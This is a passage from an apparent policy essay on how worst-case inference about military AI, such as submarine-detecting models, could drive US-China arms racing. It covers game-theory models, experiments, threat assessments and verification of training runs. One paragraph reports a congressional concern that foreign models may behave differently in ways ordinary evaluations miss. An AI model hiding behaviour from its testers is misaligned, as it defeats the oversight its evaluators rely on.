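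If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power faces a 60% chance of attack and expects to lose 30 units. If it tries to arm, it expects to lose 25.5, including the cost of the programme, so it always tries. Without inspections, it tries to arm only 40% of the time and has weapons 20% of the time. That deters the more cautious opportunists, and the chance of an attack falls to 50%. The small power then expects to lose 25 units whether or not it tries to arm.

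A small power can therefore rely on doubt about its weapons instead of paying for them. Even the big power may gain, because it faces an armed opponent less often. But doubt also leads opportunists to sometimes attack an armed country they would have left alone had they known it was armed. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not buy them even with its weakness exposed, the benefit disappears and inspections are better for the big power.

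This argument suits a defender's countermeasures better than an attacker's detection model, because the small power in Baliga and Sjöström's model wants its weapons mainly for self-defence. A state that might have excellent decoys could deter an attack on its submarines without paying for the decoys. The possibility that a state has an excellent detection model is more likely to frighten its rival into arming, because such a model would threaten the rival's means of retaliation.

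### Why the models disagree

The four models seem to give contradictory advice about secrecy because each concerns a different decision.

| Model | The danger | When knowing more helps | When knowing more hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | A team cuts corners and causes an accident | Enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage | Skill matters more and enmity is high |
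| **Emery-Xu and colleagues** | A state cuts corners and causes an accident | A small lead often fails to win | A small lead nearly always wins and enmity is high |
| **Debs and Monteiro** | A state attacks a programme that may not exist | The threat of attack can deter visible arming | Outside the model's main result |
| **Baliga and Sjöström (2008)** | A weak state arms, or a strong one attacks by mistake | Arming is too expensive even for a state whose weakness is exposed | An exposed state would arm for protection |

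The models also differ in what a state can do with the information. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that sees its rival arming can threaten to stop it by force. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state cannot make this threat and can only try to win. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the strong state may attack once it learns that the other state is weak. Because it cannot credibly promise not to, the weak state arms before the inspectors come.

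The result that transparency brings peace looks particularly fragile for an AI model that finds submarines, because it requires a rival to have enough time to notice the programme and attack it. A state may have years to react to a new network of underwater sensors but only days to react to a training run. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who found that a programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its mere existence does.

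It is also unclear how much a small lead matters. Being slightly better at finding submarines might matter very little until a navy can find them all, and then matter a great deal. Two rivals could probably compare capabilities safely while they are far from that point, but the same comparison might persuade both to rush an untested system into service when they are close to it. A state that assumes the worst about its rival will tend to think that point is close.

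### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments can test whether fear alone makes people attack. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) invented a game in which two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to decide whether to press a button. If neither does, both keep their money. If one presses first, that player pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer retaliate. The only financial reason to press is to avoid the larger loss.

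Almost half of the participants pressed a button to attack the other player when both had working buttons, but only one of 26 did when the other player's button didn't work. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) explain in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* that this difference points to fear, because players with the only working button could still have attacked out of spite. In a version that divided participants into arbitrary groups, group membership made little difference, with 32% attacking a member of the other group and 29% a member of their own.

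The 2017 experiment repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each received 1,000 yen, about $9, and an attack cost the victim only 500 yen. This time 19.3% attacked, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.4% to 25.2%. The rate was the same whether or not the partner was in the same group. It was 30% among men and about 5% among women.

In the thesis *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic describes holding back as clearly the better choice, because players have no reasonable grounds to expect an attack. This seems too harsh on players who attacked in the original game. If two players who both try to attack are equally likely to be first, attacking pays when the other player tries to attack more than about 18% of the time. Almost half did, so the fear of attack was justified and self-fulfilling. In the 2017 version, attacking pays only above about 33%. The actual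 rate was well below that, so the fear was mistaken, and those who attacked lost money on average.

The lower stakes may explain why fewer people attacked in 2017, but the two experiments also used different participants and time limits. We can't infer from either one how often governments would attack. The players were spending a few dollars, could not talk to each other and knew that a successful attack would remove all danger of retaliation, whereas leaders are unlikely to be that certain about an attack on a rival's nuclear submarines.

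Real national rivalries seem to matter more than arbitrary groups. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries reports a version of the game with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots. In a second study, 127 American adults watched real television interviews with experts. Those who saw a more positive picture of economic ties with China attacked Chinese players less, and those who saw a more negative one attacked them more. Most attacks still seemed to be defensive.

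Surveys suggest that asking people to think about the other side may not help. In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics and found patterns consistent with the security dilemma in both countries. They also found that encouraging people to take the rival's perspective can backfire if the rival seems to threaten their identity or goals. This could happen if imagining the rival's point of view convinces people that the rival really is hostile. Abbe (2026), in a US military monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also discusses the risks of using perspective-taking to correct misperception.

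Bell and Quek (2025) tested other reminders in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, surveying people in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted people to consider whether weapons were offensive or defensive, how much the two economies depended on each other, the role of nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's actions affect the other. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat. This is fair evidence that a few sentences won't calm the public, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a state changed the weapons it bought.

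Working in groups may make officials slower to change their minds. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less after receiving new information. If committees estimate capabilities the same way, they could keep believing a frightening early report about a detection model despite later evidence against it. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, finds that feeling powerful also makes people overestimate threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. Leaders of the strongest states may therefore be no calmer than leaders of weak ones.

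Reassurance works to some extent. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested the theory that peaceful states can identify themselves through cooperative gestures that require enough sacrifice to be believed. Players in their experiment used such gestures but cooperated less than the theory predicts, and success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

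Better information may also fail to prevent conflict if one side is about to become stronger. In the laboratory experiments in Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), conflict became much more common when players could not commit to future restraint, but private information made no significant difference. The experiments used a simple game, but they suggest that a state could know exactly how good its rival's detection model was and still fear what the rival would do with the next version.

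### Preventive attack

A preventive attack is one a state launches now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. In the invented example, it would rarely make sense. The state expects to lose only about 19 units if it hedges, so even an attack that was certain to succeed would be better only if the state lost less than that by attacking. A minister who took the worst case as fact would expect to lose 210 units by hedging and might approve an attack with losses of 200, more than ten times what the evidence justified.

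An attack costing more than 210 units would be worse than the hedge however likely the system was. But if quieter submarines would reduce the loss only from 1,000 to 800, a successful attack costing 600 would be better than the hedge once the probability passed about 74%. States with no good way to protect their forces are therefore the most likely to be tempted to attack.

An attack might also fail. The owner of a detection model can keep copies in many places, so destroying a data centre might delay the next version without eliminating the current one. Sensors, cables and patrol aircraft are better targets, but attacking them would probably start the war the attacker wanted to avoid.

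Most writing on preventive attack and AI is about artificial general intelligence, which could shift power in every area. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke preventive action even if such a strike is technically infeasible. In the same collection, Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Both arguments apply fairly well to narrow AI, because a state can fear for its submarines whether the threat comes from a general system or a specialised one.

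Mueller also points out that a state could attack covertly, through sabotage, hacking or assassination. The victim might struggle to prove who was responsible, which weakens the threat of retaliation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess this proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. It depends on rivals detecting the bid in time. They might notice a huge project to build a general system, but they probably would not notice a small cluster training a sonar model, and they could easily sabotage a civilian project by mistake.

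Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways a race to general AI might lead to preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on general AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A narrow capability could create a similar temptation. A navy that can find its rival's submarines today may expect the rival to hedge by building quieter ones that would end this advantage in ten years, which gives the navy a reason to attack before then.

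Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often than in models where they know those shifts in advance. A government that is unsure whether its rival's detection model will ever work has a reason to wait, especially if it can hedge in the meantime. Debs and Monteiro reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because the shift in their model is large, fast and hidden until it is complete.

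Rendall and colleagues, also writing mainly about general AI, doubt that governments would judge such risks well in a crisis. Officials might have to decide quickly while sorting through large amounts of AI-generated information. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. This is perhaps the most serious danger of a narrow hacking capability. Each side might expect the other to back down, because the rival would think it held the advantage and the victim would not know it had lost one.

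## How the United States and China respond to each other's AI

If worst-case inference is driving American and Chinese policy, there should be programmes that officials justified by a rival capability nobody had confirmed at the time. Officials should also have treated that capability as a fact, because protection against an unconfirmed threat may be a sensible hedge. A programme would not count as evidence if it answers a weapon the rival has already used or if officials would have approved it anyway.

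Both governments keep much of their reasoning secret, and China publishes less of it than the United States does. A lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that none exist, and most public examples will be American.

### AlphaGo and Project Maven

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania describes the match as a turning point for Chinese military thinkers, who held seminars on what it meant for war. Go has far too many positions for a computer to check every one, so a program that plays it well has to judge which moves look promising, much as commanders do in battle.

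AlphaGo's public victories showed only that it could play Go, a game in which both players see the whole board and the rules never change. The United States had not shown that it could turn such a program into a system for commanding troops, so a Chinese project to match an American system of that kind would have been a response to an unconfirmed capability. But Chinese strategists seem to have been at least as interested in what AI could do for their own forces.

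In April 2017, the US Defense Department started Project Maven to identify objects in drone video with AI, because its analysts had more footage than they could watch. Chinese military writers followed American projects of this kind closely, but Maven was public and its first task was modest, so they didn't have to assume the worst to take it seriously. In July 2017, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Maven is unlikely to have been the main cause, since it had begun only three months earlier.

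China has remained interested in such systems. CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that many were for software to help commanders make decisions. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. By then the United States, Israel and Ukraine all had decision-support systems that China could read about, so its interest in having one was not evidence of worst-case inference.

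### DeepSeek

American reactions to the Chinese company DeepSeek were much louder. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as the best American models. The chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, American agencies could test it, but they could not check how much it had cost to build. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier experiments.

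Later official judgments were measured. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, in which officials wrote that in 2024 Chinese developers had "narrowed the performance gap" with American models "currently leading the field". They also wrote that links between China's companies and armed forces gave the military "an opportunity" to adopt recent private breakthroughs, but they did not claim that it had done so successfully.

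In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, which suggests that Chinese developers are weaker than they look. Yet the report also found that Chinese models are becoming riskier and may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The concern is reasonable, since a hidden flaw can survive routine testing. But it also means that a good test result no longer reassures anyone, and officials could raise the same concern about any foreign model.

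The committee also had a commercial reason for concern. Its chairmen compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, a goal that would make sense even if Chinese models had no military value.

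### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He ordered an "AI-first" force that would have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In one of seven lead projects, elite units and technologists would test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another aimed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each of the seven had six months to produce a first demonstration.

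The public text never mentions China or a Chinese system. Its closest reference is a plan for better simulations "to ensure we stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". Hegseth claimed that the United States already led its adversaries in adopting military AI, and attributed the race to the pace of innovation in America's own private sector. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report another domestic motive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, thought the department had used too little AI.

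On this evidence, the strategy was not a response to an unconfirmed Chinese capability. It does have a classified annex, which might cite some.

Hegseth's view of risk was closer to worst-case reasoning. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems do not do quite what their users intend. He did not estimate either risk, and he told officials to weigh such trade-offs "as if we were at war". In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that knows it is well ahead has room to be careful, but Hegseth claimed a lead and still called for the haste of a close race.

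Seventeen days before Hegseth's memorandum, Pentagon officials wrote in their annual report, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate or humiliate China," according to SCMP's *Pentagon says Chinese aircraft carriers, 6th-generation fighters make US 'vulnerable'* (2025). The memorandum repeatedly called for "Military AI Dominance". Hegseth may have chosen the phrase for an American audience, but a cautious Chinese analyst would probably give it more weight than the earlier reassurance, because it came with orders and deadlines.

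### China's five-year plan

In March 2026, China's legislature passed the country's 15th five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalled that five years earlier Chinese policymakers had worried about falling too far behind the United States and thought they were still catching up. Many researchers saw more confidence in the new plan.

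American policy clearly influenced China's five-year plan. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. It calls for work on high-performance AI chips and the software to support them, according to AI News (2026). The export controls were public and already hurting Chinese companies, so China had reason to want these without guessing about any secret American capability.

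The two countries can get into a spiral even if neither overestimates what the other's models can do. Washington restricts chip exports to China partly because it fears Chinese military AI. Beijing responds by building its own chip industry, which Washington may then take as a sign of military ambition.

The controls are only part of the explanation, since China has had ambitions in high technology for decades. BISI's *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* also cites China's ageing population. More robots in farming and textile factories could relieve labour shortages, and China would want them even if the United States had no AI.

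### What the threat assessments claim

American intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the 2025 edition. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition, and the director of national intelligence, Gabbard (2026), summarizes it in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*.

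| Date and source | Claim about China | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2025** (Dawn) | It has a strategy to become "the world's most influential AI power by 2030" | "Almost certainly" |
| **March 2025** (Dawn) | Its military plans to use language models to create fake news and enable attacks on networks | "Likely" |
| **December 2025** (DefenseScoop) | Its models have come closer to the leading American ones | None |
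| **March 2026** (Gabbard) | It is "the most capable competitor" in AI | None, beyond "assesses" |
| **March 2026** (Defense One) | It is "driving AI adoption at scale" | None |

The expressions of probability are all about China's plans, while the claims about capability are general and have no probability attached. American agencies use "almost certainly" for a chance of at least 95%, which is justified for a plan to lead in AI by 2030 because China announced one in 2017. Gabbard was much more exact about missiles, saying that the number of missiles from China, Russia and three other countries able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She gave no comparable figure for AI, probably because no one knows what to count.

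These are not worst-case estimates. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) warns against "thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us". An article in The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's treatment of technology but criticized it for hedging on the most pressing threats, including the most likely scenario in a crisis over Taiwan.

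Some press reports were less cautious than their sources. Gabbard said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions. The published text of her statement does not link them to any country, but Defense One described the operation as run by China. Similarly, The Washington Times (2026) described a report on air warfare as an "internal Chinese military report", though it had appeared in the Chinese military's own newspaper. According to the report, air warfare will "inevitably" come to depend on AI, which many American officers also believe.

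China publishes no annual counterpart to the American assessment. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and upset the strategic balance. The warning shows that Chinese officials were aware, at least in general terms, of the danger of misjudging a rival, but it is poor evidence of how they judge particular American systems.

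### Does each side think the other is ahead?

Both governments publicly claim to lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "We are leading China, and all others", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" when he explained an American proposal for talks. Digital Watch's *Global AI race intensifies as China claims leadership in strategic technologies* describes a report in which China's main planning agency claims world leadership in the research, development and use of AI.

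People who write about China's armed forces are less confident. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese military-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. They found that the military's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed American capabilities by the middle of the century, and that many Chinese decision-makers were beginning to see that integrating AI would be difficult and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. Sam Bresnick's earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found similar worries about technical obstacles.

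CSET found much the same in the requests for bids, which emphasize countering what the Chinese military sees as American advantages, especially at sea and in space. It also found that China wants AI to help make up for perceived weaknesses among its own officers. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that some of these researchers have used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems.

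These writers may exaggerate their own side's problems. An officer who wants money for better data networks has a reason to call the current ones inadequate, just as Michael had a reason to say that the Pentagon used too little AI. But the Chinese military also spends money on fixing the weaknesses it describes, which makes the complaints easier to believe.

Americans worry more about losing their lead than about being behind, although some see fields where China may have an advantage. In August 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that China was collecting factory and other physical-world data that companies could not scrape from the internet. The commission thought this might help China build better robots for civilian and military use, and its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation.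 The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) accused the commission of hype and, in its headline, mocked it for wanting to copy China. The article also quoted Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, who said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

American officials were much less confident during the missile gap. But even a confident state may hurry to use its lead if it expects that lead to shrink.

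If Beijing was behind the request for access to Mythos, it was at least looking for evidence about an American system.

### The contest under the sea

Submarine detection is the closest the two countries come to the hypothetical example of a state that fears for its submarines. CSET found numerous Chinese requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines. Across all fields, most of the requests it studied had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, and none was for a major weapons system. CSET concluded that the Chinese military was experimenting, but still urged Washington to invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors.

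That advice looks like an ordinary hedge against a capability that nobody has confirmed. CSET presented the requests as evidence of what China wants, not as proof that the capability exists, and recommended continued monitoring to "right-size" the challenge. Decoys are also fairly cheap and would be useful against older kinds of sonar.

Macias, Chang and colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder conclusion from ship movements in *China’s Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance*. They used data on more than 200 vessels to compare Chinese research ships with those of 47 other countries. The Chinese ships spent a significantly larger share of their time on the high seas near critical infrastructure such as data cables, and were in the top fifth of vessels by this measure in four of five years.

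Macias and colleagues have good reason to suspect that some of this work is military. US Navy officials have testified that measurements of temperature, salinity and currents help the Chinese navy improve its sonar, and a submarine-finding model would need the same data. But no one can tell from the ships' tracks what China would do in a war. A fifth of vessels will rank in the top fifth whatever they are doing, and a ship surveying the seabed for scientists may follow much the same route as one surveying it for a navy. Macias and colleagues nevertheless treat a plausible danger as certain when they write that China "would undoubtedly seek to sabotage" the infrastructure in a future conflict.

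By late 2026, concern about China's undersea progress had become common in Washington. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on Chinese efforts to narrow the American advantage. Two weeks later, *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage* (Demarest, 2026) quoted a warning that China was "pushing and pushing and pushing" with missile submarines and underwater drones. These programmes are visible, so the concern does not depend on guesses about AI. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concluded that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent" despite advances in AI.

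China is also responding to a known capability, the underwater listening networks that the United States has used since the early Cold War. Peck (2025), in *China’s military wants to target US undersea sensor network*, reports a US naval professor's finding that Chinese experts believe the American system "suffers from a number of vulnerabilities". Analysts who assumed the worst about American detection would probably not dwell on its faults.

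### Other reasons to build

Commercial competition explains much of the spending on general models in both countries. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that China is running several AI races of its own. Some of its companies talk about building artificial general intelligence, but policymakers and most of the industry care more about making models cheaper, getting people to use them and putting AI into machines. He attributed this partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. A government that feared a superior American system would soon defeat it would probably concentrate what computing power it had on catching up.

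Armed forces also learn from watching wars. Gabbard said AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and Lonergan points to its use in Ukraine and the Middle East. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Pentagon warns China’s military buildup makes US more vulnerable* (2025), the Pentagon believes China is drawing lessons from Russia's failures in Ukraine. An army that has seen drones destroy tanks has a good reason to buy drones, whatever it believes about its rival's secret programmes. These wars probably explain the demand for targeting software and drone swarms better than worst-case inference does, but they do little to explain the demand for submarine detection.

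Prestige also matters, though it is hard to separate from the other motives. Lonergan quotes the call in China's five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins". Leaders who talk like this would want to be first even if they felt safe.

China may also want military AI for expansion. American intelligence agencies think China is building forces that could take Taiwan, although Gabbard added that it probably prefers to gain control of the island without war. A navy preparing for an invasion would want to find American submarines no matter how good American AI was. If expansion is the main motive, the deterrence model fits better than the spiral model, and American restraint would not end the Chinese programme. The same weapons would help China keep American forces away from its coast, so its purchases cannot show which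 motive is stronger.

The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China's production of nuclear weapons had slowed. Yet Beijing would have good reason to build more missiles and submarines quickly if it believed American AI would soon be able to find them. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing may feel less threatened by the United States than it did around 2021. He also mentioned the overhaul of China's missile force after a corruption scandal, which could have slowed production regardless of what China's leaders feared. The slowdown is difficult to reconcile with panic in Beijing, but because of the overhaul it is only modest evidence against worst-case inference.

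### How much of the race is a story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the race to superintelligence is partly a story told in the United States. He sees little sign that China has committed to such a race, but thinks constant talk of one could persuade both countries to start. Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

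Some of the people who warn about Chinese competition in AI also benefit from the warnings. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such actions would also help Meta. Official assessments can serve a similar purpose. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the emphasis on Chinese competition to put pressure on the government to reconsider cuts to research budgets. The warnings may still be sincere, just as British admirals in 1909 probably believed in the naval scare from which they stood to gain.

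The main reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China is building up its military, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. The Chinese military has also made thousands of AI-related requests. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is mostly about general AI far beyond human ability, so one can accept it and still worry about narrower Chinese capabilities such as sonar.

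It applies better to proposals such as the US-China commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. If China was not racing then, a huge and public American programme would have given it a reason to start.

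## Ways to reduce the uncertainty and what they cost

Two rivals that fear each other's submarine-finding models could both save money by agreeing not to build them and letting each other check. Governments have rarely made such agreements, even about weapons that are much easier to inspect than software.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain it, because a state could remove that fear by giving inspectors enough access. But the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy in a war.

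### Why arms control is rare

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with an arms race or a war. They can also make a deal, in which the first state stays unarmed and the second rewards it with concessions. In each round, let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds, k its cost, and T what the first state gains from success compared with getting caught. Let S be the value that the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most the second state can offer as a reward. If monitoring catches a secret programme with probability τ, and the small discount for waiting is ignored, the first state complies when

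[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which the state loses if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if monitoring detects it first. The table uses invented values of 100 for S, 500 for T and 10 for k.

| Chance of success in one round (λ) | Expected gain from cheating | Detection rate needed (τ) |
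|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 11% |
| 10% | 40 | 33% |
| 20% | 90 | 88% |
| 25% | 115 | No rate is high enough |

The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. If the inspectors learn too much, the other state may do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping its promises. Suppose this happens once monitoring can catch half of all cheating. A deal is then possible in the second row, with a detection rate between 33% and 50%, but not in the third.

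Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, even when the deal covers a decisive capability. This result depends on their assumption that little arming can happen in one round, which the case in the bottom row of the table violates. A sonar model that takes three days to train might violate it too, unless monitors could report the training within hours. A state would have much more time to respond to a rival fitting out a fleet with sensors and weapons, because that takes years.

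Two other assumptions in the model are doubtful for AI. The first is that everyone learns immediately when a programme succeeds, but the owner of an AI system that can find submarines may prefer to keep it secret. The second is that there are no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because an honest state may be punished anyway.

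To learn whether a rival's model could detect its submarines, a navy would have to play the model recordings of them. The rival could keep the recordings and train on them to improve its model. The two navies could run the test on a sealed computer that erased everything except the score, but both would have to trust whoever built it.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the 1987 missile treaty

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three sets of negotiations. These negotiations concerned arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

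In Iraq, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which hid weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some of their analysts pointed out that Saddam might be protecting himself.

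Many accounts say instead that Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing. Coe and Vaynman, following the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, reject this for lack of evidence. Saddam reportedly feared that removing all doubt would encourage his enemies to attack, which fits either explanation. Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off, since American leaders had other reasons for wanting to remove him.

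Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how little war material it had. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany and feared that France would stop believing it. A navy with a poor detection model might refuse inspectors for the same reason, and its rival would probably conclude that it was hiding a good one.

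The 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either. In the second round of talks, the United States suggested inspecting only one production facility, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

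The sensor worked because negotiators could define a banned missile by its physical features. Nobody has a comparable definition for software that finds submarines. An outside body could run the inspections and report only whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq gives them a reason for distrust.

### Monitoring large training runs

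Most proposals for checking AI agreements focus on computing power. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint office would compare these with lists of chips, and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

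Daley worries most that solving one problem of verification makes others worse. More detailed records give more assurance but may expose secrets. Hiding part of the records protects the secrets but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Better AI tools for analysing the records would help each side catch cheating, but also work out things the other never meant to disclose. Software built three years after the two countries sign might extract a great deal from a log that looked harmless at the time.

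No technical standard determines how much doubt is acceptable. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

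Even a well-run agreement of this kind would miss many specialised systems. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not catch a sonar model that needed a thousandth as much. A threshold low enough to catch it would also cover many ordinary commercial and academic projects, giving each side far more to inspect and more secrets to protect. The engineer Eric Drexler notes in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that general trends in model size cannot predict the skills of specialised models. His examples include a theorem-proving system in which a very large model divides up the problem and a model about a hundredth of its size searches for the proof.

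Declarations would be more useful against hacking, because a model such as Mythos can learn to hack through general training. A worried government would learn that a powerful new model was coming and could start repairing its networks, but it still wouldn't know how well the model could attack them.

### A rule that allows only narrow AI

Aguirre's proposal to forgo superhuman general-purpose AI would remove one source of doubt. If a rival complied, it could not acquire a dangerous narrow capability as a by-product of a superhuman general model. Foreign agencies could then concentrate on finding dedicated programmes, and finding none would be stronger evidence than it is now that the rival lacks the capability.

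The rule would not show how good the permitted systems were, and it might improve them by freeing researchers and chips from work on general models for use on specialised ones. Outsiders would also have fewer publicly sold general models to test. Somebody would have to decide whether a system that could analyse sonar, plan patrols and write software still counted as narrow. To check, inspectors would need to test it on many tasks, including some its owner would want to keep secret.

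### Hotlines, testing standards and rules for drones

Confidence-building measures require much less of rivals. They are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that reduce doubt between rivals without limiting arms. Lonergan puts the American and Chinese plans for AI talks in this category because they include no enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of power unchanged. Lonergan looks to the Cold War for guidance, but expects both the present rivalry and the nature of AI to create new difficulties and opportunities.

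The Cold War record is moderately encouraging about rivals' ability to reduce the risk of accidents. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed how easily they might misjudge each other. In 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea, and the agreement has a good reputation. Neither side learned from these measures how well the other's weapons worked.

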